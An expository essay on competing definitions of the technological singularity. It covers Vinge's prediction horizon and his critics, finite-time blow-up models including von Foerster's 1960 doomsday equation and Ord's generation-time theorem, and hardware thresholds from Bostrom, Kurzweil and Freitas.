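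In 1998 Vinge added that leading research groups would no longer face crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. He also expected programmers to stop specifying every step of very large systems and use less deterministic methods borrowed from biology. He thought that ten or fifteen years later, people might best describe the most powerful systems in terms that apply to animals.

Observers can roughly check most of these signs, but the signs concern the approach to the singularity. Vinge expected the singularity itself to surprise even the researchers who caused it, and imagined them protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters". None of the signs directly measures how well people can predict. Employment figures and the speed at which ideas spread are proxies, and each could change for reasons unrelated to superhuman minds.

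### What Vinge wrote about hardware

Vinge's 1993 paper offers some support for defining the singularity by hardware. He writes that the first three routes depend in large part on better computer hardware, which had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and he bases his forecast "largely on this trend". The version published later that year in the *Whole Earth Review* omits the word "largely". In 2003 he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

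Vinge also treats brain-level hardware as a practical precondition. Until such hardware exists, he writes, it is "probably foolish" to expect a machine with human intelligence or more. He allows that a mind might run on weaker hardware if its builders accepted that it would think slowly, but he calls this far-fetched. He thinks it much more likely that the software will be tricky and need many false starts, in which case self-aware machines will arrive only after hardware has become substantially more powerful than the brain.

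If Vinge was right about the most likely order of events, a hardware threshold set at the brain's level would place the singularity too early, by however long the software took to develop. In the exceptional case, a slow but human-level mind would exist before the hardware reached the threshold.

Vinge also did not think that anyone knew how much computing power the brain has. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a thinking machine. A minority of those present thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than most people believed, in which case the computers could fall short by a factor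 of ten billion. The two minorities' estimates therefore differed by a factor of up to ten million.

Vinge wrote that the singularity might never happen if the largest estimate was right. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up".

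By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the best argument against the singularity: people might build hardware with enough raw power but be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He illustrated this with a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. If hardware improves from 1,000 units to a million, the logarithm goes from 3 to 6, so the software becomes at most twice as effective. Doubling that again would take a trillion units. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of software effectiveness. But when he ranked the possible futures during the 1998 debate, he put a failure to manage software complexity second in likelihood, after a very hard takeoff.

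In his 2003 notes he therefore named progress with large software projects, and with biological methods for very large systems, as two of the most important trends to watch. But in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) still based three of his four scenarios on what might happen to Moore's law. It could collapse in a catastrophe, level off, or continue long enough for people to create their successors, and he called only the last of these the singularity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) assumed that computers would keep improving exponentially and said their most important application would be "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". He called that transition the "Technological Singularity". Hardware helps him date the event and is very probably necessary for it, but his definition mentions only what people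 would use it to create.

### Whether people could predict superhuman minds

In the *Wired* interview, Vinge had said that things would be "completely unknowable" after the singularity. Most objections in Hanson's discussion were to this claim. Vinge was used to meeting people who doubted that machines could ever equal human minds, but he noted that these critics mostly accepted that machines could do this and disagreed that the aftermath would be unknowable.

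Bostrom argued that if many superhuman agents compete, some of their behaviour should follow from economic rationality. He also argued that a superintelligence will keep the values its builders gave it, as long as they make no serious mistake, so anyone who knows those values knows roughly what it will try to bring about. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This contradicted Vinge's suggestion to *Wired* that people have found no alien civilisations because those past their own singularity are too strange to interact with. In his replies, Vinge did not defend the suggestion strongly and wrote that self-destruction would be a better explanation.

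The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to limits that apply to any mind. Relativity makes it very unlikely that anyone can send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved from principles known since the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and computer scientists have proved that no computer can solve certain problems efficiently. Nielsen added that a prediction does not have to be certain to be useful. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. The limits he listed rule out some futures but don't show which of the others will happen. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could forecast about social, political and economic institutions.

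Finney responded to the popular comparison of superhuman minds to people and people to insects. He argued that insects do predict people in a limited way. A butterfly avoids large animals, and since some people try to catch butterflies, its simple model of a person as a possible threat is right often enough to be useful. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with people. Finney thought that people might similarly predict some behaviour of superhuman minds, and that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be an example. This offers limited comfort, because a cockroach that is good at avoiding feet still cannot foresee that the owners of the house have arranged to demolish it next week.

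Hanson's main argument responded to Vinge's comparison of people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People are capable of it, so they should be able to understand higher minds at least in general terms, perhaps slowly. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. For example, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but receive extraordinarily good intuitions from the rest. He continued to defend the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than before.

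Vinge's argument had depended on the milder claim from the start. Bostrom pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, since no action would look better than any other. But in 1993 Vinge had compared people to someone about to start an avalanche, who has the "freedom to establish initial conditions". That freedom is useful only if people can tell, even imperfectly, which conditions lead to better results. Vinge made a similar point in 1998, when he wrote that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about superhuman minds is a matter of life and death.

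### Ordinary unpredictability

Even the milder claim leaves open who is predicting, what they are predicting and how far ahead. During the email debate, Michael Lorrey argued that a singularity is only the horizon of a particular person's vision. As people become more intelligent they see further, so the horizon recedes and nobody ever reaches it. He thought the culture of the internet was already incomprehensible to some people in 1998. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and because such a person might not remain the same person in any ordinary sense, just as few would describe an embryo becoming a child as the embryo moving on to better things.

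If Lorrey is right, the prediction horizon has no single date. A chip designer and a farmer would reach it in different years, and an augmented person might never reach it.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo later made a simpler objection. People cannot predict the stock market, most aspects of the weather or many quantum events. Szabo argued that, by Vinge's definition, the stock market is a singularity that never stops. He also asked what was new about an unpredictable future, since futurists have always been bad at predicting it.

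People can predict a good deal about these things. Climate records give a useful probability of rain in London on a given day next year, and they rule out a temperature of 200 degrees. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same. Weather forecasts fail because small measurement errors grow, and better measurements extend the forecasts by some days. Vinge claimed that past the singularity the models themselves would fail. He explained in 1998 that he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary.

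The best reply to Szabo is that the unpredictability Vinge meant comes from minds greater than ours. In the 2001 interview, Vinge said that the future would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". He thought von Neumann had meant something different, that technology might become too advanced to follow. For Vinge, the fundamental reason for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human. Markets and storms are hard to predict, but they are not singularities in Vinge's sense because neither contains such a mind.

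A club player cannot reliably predict a strong chess program's next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. The difficulty comes from the program's superior play, as Vinge's account requires. Yet the player can be very confident that the program will win. People may likewise be able to predict some results of a superhuman mind's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves, especially if they know its goals. Chess programs have also been better than any person for decades without producing a singularity, so a mind would have to surpass people in a wide range of activities, including those that drive progress, to produce one.

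If being hard to predict is not enough, as the reply holds, an observer must first establish that minds greater than human exist and are driving progress, which is close to what Good's definition requires. One could still measure the horizon separately by scoring forecasts made one, five and ten years ahead and checking whether accuracy at each distance falls over time. But a war or a pandemic could also make forecasts worse, so falling scores alone would not show that a greater mind was responsible.

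## The mathematical definition: growth that reaches infinity in finite time

The mathematical definition uses only a formula for growth, unlike Vinge's, which depends on somebody making forecasts. If the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, that date is the singularity.

Suppose A measures how capable the best AI systems are and grows in proportion to its size, so that dA/dt = A, where dA/dt is A's rate of growth. The solution is the exponential A = A₀eᵗ, where A₀ is the starting value. A eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite on every date, because each doubling takes the same time and infinitely many doublings would take forever.

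Now let growth depend a little more strongly on size:

dA/dt = A¹⁺ᵏ, with k greater than 0.

Dividing both sides by A¹⁺ᵏ and integrating gives A⁻ᵏ = A₀⁻ᵏ − kt, which rearranges to

A = 1 ÷ (A₀⁻ᵏ − kt)^(1/k).

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1 ÷ (kA₀ᵏ), the blow-up date. With k = 1 and A₀ = 1, the formula is A = 1 ÷ (1 − t). A is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and at t = 1 it has no value. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. A smaller k only postpones the date, to t = 10 if k is 0.1 and to t = 100 if k is 0.01.

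Growth faster than exponential does not always reach infinity in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it does when dA/dt is proportional to a power of A greater than 1, but not in general. If dA/dt = A × log A, the growth rate rises without limit, yet A is finite on every date. After many doublings, the nth takes about 1/n of a unit of time, and the sum of those times is infinite. (Ray Kurzweil, better known for exponential trends, preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.) Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 is therefore not enough to infer a singularity. If that pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date.

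### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of a finite-time singularity was about population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, that the number of people on Earth would go to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people may be different, because they communicate and form coalitions. In game theory terms, people can act almost as a single player against nature instead of playing against one another as the flies do. A larger population might then protect itself better and live better, and its growth rate would rise with its size.

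To test this, they gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding any that seemed to copy another. They fitted a curve by least squares, which makes the total of the squared errors as small as possible, and got

N = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99,

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until doomsday. The typical gap between curve and data was about 7 percent. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a k of about 1.01 in the equation above, so the yearly increase was nearly proportional to the square of the population.

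The best-fitting date was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster supposedly chose the 13th because it was his birthday, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. He and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They acknowledged that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

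The date has now passed, and *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the world population as about 8.3 billion. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
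| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

World population kept up with the curve for more than three decades. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the population ahead of the formula even in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it fell behind from around 1993. The disagreement is small, since the formula and the actual count cross at about that time.

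But the mechanism had failed much earlier. The formula needs the yearly growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 percent in 1960 to 3 percent in 1994 and 14 percent in 2020. The actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, as Joel Cohen, who studies populations, told DeGeurin. The total population stayed above the curve for about thirty more years, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought that the feedback was still running. In 1960 the population was already several percent above the curve and growing at about 2 percent a year, faster than the formula required. The gap widened until about the mid-1970s, when the formula's rate overtook the actual one, and closed in the 1990s.

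In the feedback loop, more people produced more ideas and better living conditions, and better conditions produced more people. The second effect ended as countries became richer. Couples had fewer children than they could have fed, and births stopped rising with population. The global birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the model's failure to its lack of any limit on resources, but that seems doubtful because growth slowed while food supplies were still increasing.

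Biology did not stop the growth either. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts demographers' objection that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. But the formula's doubling time is about half the time left until doomsday, so it would not have dropped below nine months until the spring of 2025. Growth slowed decades before then because people began having fewer children.

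It was unclear from the start how seriously to take the forecast. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population, and according to the article's subtitle, the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted people to cut the birth rate to about half through a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, takes the article as a tongue-in-cheek case for that kind of control. Yet when critics wrote in to call the work "ridiculous", von Foerster and his coauthors defended their mathematics with spirit, and textbooks went on citing the equation, usually at face value, into the 1980s. One critic, Harold Dorn, predicted in 1962 that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time,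 but his prediction was also a poor one.

The past data also leave the date less certain than a margin of five and a half years suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a doomsday in about 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits the population record reasonably well. The margin covers only errors in fitting the formula, on the assumption that the formula is right.

### The speed explosion

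Machines might restore the link that broke, because their owners can build more of them, or faster ones, without waiting for children to grow up. The simplest model of this is the speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985, long before Chalmers combined it with Good's loop. Each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, the total is

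2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

Each doubling takes half the remaining time. After three doublings, six months remain, and after ten, about a day and a half. After twenty, the machines are a million times faster than at the start, and all the later doublings must happen in the two minutes that remain.

Suppose instead that the machines gain speed in equal steps. The second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, the fourth four times. If the first generation takes a year, the total is

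1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... years.

These terms also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. The third and fourth add up to more than a half, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. The total grows slowly, taking 31 generations to pass four years and more than 12,000 to pass ten, but it eventually exceeds any number of years, so only finitely many generations finish by any given date.

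Ord recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec found a quadratic speed-up would be enough for a speed explosion. If the first generation takes a year and the nth is n² times as fast, infinitely many generations take 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... years, or about 1.64 years in total. Speed therefore doesn't have to double each time, but the speed-up does have to continue forever, and Moore's law has required ever more researchers and money to keep going.

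### Generation times and gains

In August 2026 Ord published a theorem that covers all these sums. He calls one trip round the feedback loop, from an AI system to its improved successor, a generation, and the time it takes the generation time. Capability has a finite-time singularity if two conditions hold, and only then:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up without limit.

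If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total, however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by some date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

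Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that each generation takes a year, and that each machine's score is 2 raised to the power of its predecessor's score. Starting from 2, the scores are 4, 16 and 65,536, and the one after that has almost 20,000 digits. There is still no singularity, because the score is finite in every year. Suppose instead that each machine scores one point more than the last but takes half as long to build. If the first takes two years, the score passes every finite number within four years.

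Generation times can shrink more slowly than by halving and still produce a singularity, but a small difference in how fast they shrink can decide whether one occurs. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so no gain per generation is large enough to produce a singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, a singularity follows after about 100 years, even if the gains shrink as 1/n.

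People who track AI progress often quote doubling times, but shrinking doubling times don't necessarily lead to a singularity. Suppose each generation takes a year, and capability doubles in the first year, then rises 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold in the next three. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and six weeks, exactly as in the speed explosion. But all the doublings in a given year come from a single generation, and a singularity would need infinitely many generations in a finite time.

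This also shows that the equation dA/dt = A¹⁺ᵏ holds only if every improvement starts producing further improvements at once. With a fixed delay, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Von Foerster's equation also leaves out the delay, since a newborn counts towards N immediately but will not have children or useful ideas for many years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software around its own model, take seconds but change only a small part of what makes the system capable. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the lithography that prints the most advanced chips could take decades. Research might greatly shorten each of these times, but each probably has a minimum.

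### Testing for runaway growth

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a test that AI companies could run on their own records. The test measures p, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 percent. If capability doubles and the yearly gain also doubles, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If the yearly gain quadruples, p is 2. In the equation at the start of this section, p is 1 + k. In the economists' model of Good's loop, with computing power held fixed, p is 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 exactly when extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

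Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from a series of benchmark scores by plotting the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of the score and measuring the slope over a moving window. A slope reliably above 1 counts as evidence for a singularity, provided that electric power, memory and bandwidth are not yet limiting progress. They regard a singularity as ruled out if the slope shows no sign of exceeding 1 and those resources also cap the rate of improvement. They work through idealised cases and do not apply the test to real benchmark data.

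The mathematics behind the test is standard, but it requires p to stay above 1 by some fixed margin at every higher level of capability, and nobody can measure levels that no machine has reached. If dA/dt = A × log A, for example, p equals 1 + 1/log A, which is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as A grows. The test could therefore indicate runaway growth for years on a curve that has no singularity. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the formula, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm a singularity nor rule one out. He would still count a p above 1 as some evidence, and he suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

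The choice of zero on the scale causes a further problem. Jafari and colleagues set their capability score to zero on a reference date and say that shifting the scale does not affect their conclusions. But suppose that a score grows exponentially, so p is 1, and we add 10 points to every reading. When the original score is 10, the new score is 20 and p on the new scale is 2. The shift does not affect whether the curve ever reaches infinity, but it can change the result of a test that covers only a few years.

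### A Tuesday in 2034

The programmer's version of von Foerster's exercise is Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-serious post with a countdown clock. Pedersen took five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge;
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys;
- the time between major model releases;
- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour on the preprint server arXiv;
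- the share of code that the coding assistant Copilot writes.

Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each of the five measures, using the curve k ÷ (T − t) + c, where T is the date on which it reaches infinity, and looked for the T that fitted best. When he fitted all five together, the best T was always the latest date he allowed, because the data were close to a straight line and a hyperbola with a very distant T is almost straight. Taken separately, four of the five also fitted a line better than a hyperbola. Only the count of papers had a best date of its own, a Tuesday in 2034. When Pedersen later corrected three wrong MMLU scores, that date did not change, because it depended only on the count of papers.

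Pedersen concludes that the only curve heading to infinity at a finite date measures researchers' excitement, not what machines can do. The choice of series largely determined this result. MMLU scores and shares of code cannot exceed 100 percent, so neither could follow a hyperbola to infinity, and the Copilot series had only two data points.

Even the paper count is weaker evidence than it looks. Pedersen compares hyperbolas with lines and dismisses exponentials because they never reach infinity. But exponential curves also bend upwards, and a hyperbola fitted to one will still give a date for reaching infinity. For a count growing at 25 percent a year, the hyperbola that matches its slope and curvature today reaches infinity about nine years from now. Someone who repeats the fit next year will get a date one year later, and so on indefinitely. A date that keeps getting later as new data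 arrive is therefore a sign of ordinary exponential growth.

### Infinity and physical limits

Any two people given the same formula will calculate the same blow-up date, whereas they could disagree about where Vinge's prediction horizon lies. But real growth cannot follow the formula to infinity. Computers need a minimum amount of energy to erase each bit of information, so with a finite power supply they can process only a finite amount of it. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Researchers who use these models usually mean that the curve will describe events well for a while and that something will interrupt the trend before the blow-up date.

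Some measures can reach infinity while the property they track stays finite. One example is the average time between a machine's failures. If the machine stops failing, that time becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100 percent. The time horizon used by the research group METR behaves similarly. It is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but the system might still be bad at others. Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had one infinity at the event horizon and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the first came from the choice of coordinates and that only the second was a real feature of the theory.

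In one respect, the definition is less sensitive to the choice of scale than Good's argument is. Chalmers conceded that the case for an intelligence explosion might hold on one scale of intelligence and fail on its logarithm. A finite-time singularity on the original scale is also one on the logarithmic scale, because a quantity that grows to infinity and its logarithm reach infinity on the same date.

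The formula can still be informative as a description of a limited period of growth. Von Foerster's curve summarised nearly two thousand years of population history in one formula, and the economist Michael Kremer later found that growth rates had been roughly proportional to population over about a million years. Ord expects that an intelligence explosion, if one happens, may follow such a curve only while generation times are falling. Once they reach their minimum, growth would become exponential, though very fast, and later level off as capability approached some ceiling. The laws of physics might set that ceiling, or a lack of training data or the limits of silicon chips might set it much sooner.

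The definition also excludes changes that most people would want it to include. If AI made research permanently ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. But the growth curve would keep its shape, so a curve without a singularity would still not have one.

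## The hardware threshold: machines that out-compute the brain

Machines cross a hardware threshold when their computing power passes a chosen level, usually that of a human brain, regardless of the shape of the growth curve.

A hardware threshold is easier to measure than the other definitions. Engineers can count the transistors on a chip and read its clock speed, and two people who run the same program on the same supercomputer will get almost the same score. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a machine surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, or for how far ahead people can predict. With a hardware threshold, people who disagree about what intelligence is could still agree on the date a machine crossed it.

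The trend is also long and fairly steady. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) traces it back through the whole twentieth century. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) notes that it continued through the changes from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, and then to integrated circuits.

Hardware also sets a limit, since no program can make a machine perform more operations per second than its parts allow. Bostrom used this limit to explain why AI research stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers' computers then performed about a million operations per second, which he compared with the brain of an insect, so the researchers' failures are weak evidence about what more powerful machines can do.

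The brain's own processing power is a natural threshold. Kurzweil quotes Sandberg calling the brain "an existence proof" that matter arranged in a certain way can produce a mind. That much processing is therefore enough for human intelligence if it is organised as it is in the brain, a conclusion that doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Someone would still have to work out how to organise it, however, and a better program might need less hardware.

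Some writers already use "singularity" to mean the point at which computers match the brain. *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019) credits Vinge with using the word for the convergence of the capacities of brains and computers, although his definition concerned the minds people would create with such computers. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter attributes much of the optimism about a singularity to two separate beliefs: that a single computer will match the brain's raw power within 20 to 30 years, and that software will not lag far behind.

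### Matching one brain

Bostrom's paper is about when superintelligence might arrive, and he does not define the singularity in it. But it contains the simplest version of the hardware calculation. He multiplies four rough figures for the brain:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second.

He thinks the true value cannot be much higher but might be much lower, because many neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He takes a lower figure from Moravec, who compared the retina with robot-vision programs that find edges in images. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave 10¹⁴. That figure would be enough only if programmers replaced each group of about 1,000 neurons with something much simpler that does the same job.

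In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Its speed would have to double about six times to reach 10¹⁴ and about sixteen times to reach 10¹⁷. Assuming a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to pass 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had machines that fast to experiment on.

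A thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the predicted date by only ten doublings of hardware performance, or ten to fifteen years. This is an advantage of the method as long as hardware keeps doubling at that rate. If hardware improved by a fixed amount each year instead, the same disagreement would make the wait a thousand times longer or shorter.

The first forecast came true on time. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, passing Moravec's figure. The postscript also mentions a project to simulate neurons in much finer detail, which would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for a whole brain. A machine can therefore exceed one estimate of the brain's computing power and fall far short of another. For example, *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes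 that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at 488 petaFLOPS or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, had already reached the level needed to simulate a brain. That is correct for the lower of Kurzweil's two figures, 10¹⁶, but Fugaku is about twenty times too slow for the higher one, 10¹⁹.

Bostrom never claimed that the hardware would be enough for superintelligence. In 2008 he clarified that he thought the chance of superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50 percent.

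### A billion times humanity

Kurzweil places the singularity well after machines match the brain. On a question-and-answer page about the book, he describes it as the point when technical progress is so fast that unenhanced human intelligence cannot follow it. He calls machines that match human intelligence "just the precursor". He defines the singularity by the pace of progress and uses hardware to date it.

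He estimates that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would reproduce what every region of the brain does, and that simulating the details of every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹. At the lower figure, the brains of ten billion people together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. He then estimates how much computing the world will buy in a year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
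| World spending on computing in a year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Calculations per second bought that year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | About equal | A billion times as much |

Specialised chips and idle computers on the internet might raise the early-2030s total to 10²⁹. Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity, because it is not yet a "profound expansion of our intelligence". He sets the date at 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to be a billion times all human intelligence.

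AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that nothing special seems to happen at a billion times humanity. If machines equalled all human brains in the early 2030s, that ought to be disruptive already. AI Impacts allows that the figure might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. This seems right. The brain is known to be sufficient for human intelligence, and Kurzweil loses that justification by moving the threshold to a billion times humanity, which no similar fact singles out. Penguin's description of one of his later books keeps the date of 2045 but describes the event as people connecting their brains to AI and becoming a million times more intelligent. Both things could happen in the same year, but the date seems more settled than the increase in intelligence it is supposed to mark.

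Kurzweil explains the growth in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), with three variables. V is the computing power that a given sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds the resources that people spend on computing, N, which also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both N and V, so that

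dW/dt = c₂NV, which gives W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃ ÷ c₄) e^(c₄t)].

The exponent now grows exponentially too. Kurzweil thinks this fits the historical record, since the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. The model assumes that each unit of knowledge is as useful as the last, so growing budgets can only speed progress up. This leaves out Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find.

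The appendix also gives a slightly different date. The curve that Kurzweil fits to past computers reaches 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2049. In 2045 it is at roughly one-fortieth of that level, but it rises so steeply that it closes the gap in only about four years.

W is very large in this model but finite on every date, so Kurzweil's event is not a finite-time singularity. He writes in the book's *Epilogue* (2005) that the singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory, or any other measurable attribute", and he estimates that the universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. He defends the word "singularity" by comparing the event to the event horizon of a black hole.

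### Processing per kilogram

Bostrom and Kurzweil date their thresholds by how much computing a machine does or a sum of money buys. The size of the machine makes no difference to either date. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an article about the possible minds of extraterrestrials, divides by mass instead. His Sentience Quotient, or SQ, is

SQ = log₁₀(I ÷ M),

where I is the number of bits a brain processes per second and M is its mass in kilograms. Each extra point means ten times as much processing per kilogram.

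Freitas sets the bottom of the scale by imagining a single neuron as heavy as the universe (10⁵² kg) that takes the age of the universe (10¹⁸ seconds) to process one bit. He sets the top using a limit that Hans Bremermann derived from quantum mechanics. A kilogram of matter contains energy equal to mc², and dividing this by Planck's constant gives about 10⁵⁰ bits per second.

| Processor | SQ |
|---|---|
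| Slowest imaginable brain | −70 |
| Most plants | about −2 |
| Venus flytrap | about +1 |
| Apple II home computer | +5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | about +9 |
| Human being | +13 |
| Brain made of superconducting switches | +23 |
| Physical limit | +50 |

The human value comes from one neuron, which weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kg and processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second. Dividing 10³ by 10⁻¹⁰ gives 10¹³, or +13. Freitas had calculated about +10 in an earlier version, in *Xenology* (1979). There he started with the whole brain's processing rate, divided it by 10,000 because so much of the brain's activity is redundant, and then divided by a body mass of 100 kg. Using the mass of the body instead of the 1.4 kg brain accounts for almost two of the three points of difference. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) uses a similar ratio, computing power per kilogram.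 Its figures for the brain, 10¹⁶ operations per second and 1.4 kg, would give almost +16 if one operation counts as one bit.

Because Freitas calculates the SQ from a single neuron, the number of neurons in a brain does not affect it. He finds that all animals with neurons, including honeybees and microscopic rotifers, score within several points of a human. People are far more intelligent than bees, so the difference must lie mostly in something the SQ leaves out, such as the number of neurons and how they connect. Freitas accepts this, saying that the SQ sets only the "maximum potential intellect" and that a brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid if it were tiny or badly programmed.

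### Density and speed together

None of these authors states the density-speed inequality. It is a reconstruction that combines the brain as a yardstick, from Bostrom and Kurzweil, with Freitas's idea of dividing by size. Let d be the number of processing elements per unit of volume, and f the number of operations each element performs per second. The product form of the inequality is

d × f for the machine > d × f for the brain.

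The joint form requires the machine to win on each count separately:

d for the machine > d for the brain, and f for the machine > f for the brain.

Freitas's ratio is a product form that uses mass instead of volume. He assumes that a neuron weighs 10⁻¹⁰ kg and processes at least 1,000 bits per second. A kilogram therefore contains 10¹⁰ neurons, and multiplying that by the rate per neuron gives 10¹³ again. Taking the logarithm shortens the numbers without changing which machine ranks higher.

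Any machine that passes the joint form also passes the product form, but a machine can pass the product form without passing the joint form. Suppose a brain has 1,000 elements in some small volume, each performing one operation per second, while a machine has 10 elements in the same volume, each performing 1,000. The machine's product is higher, 10,000 to 1,000, but its density is only a hundredth of the brain's.

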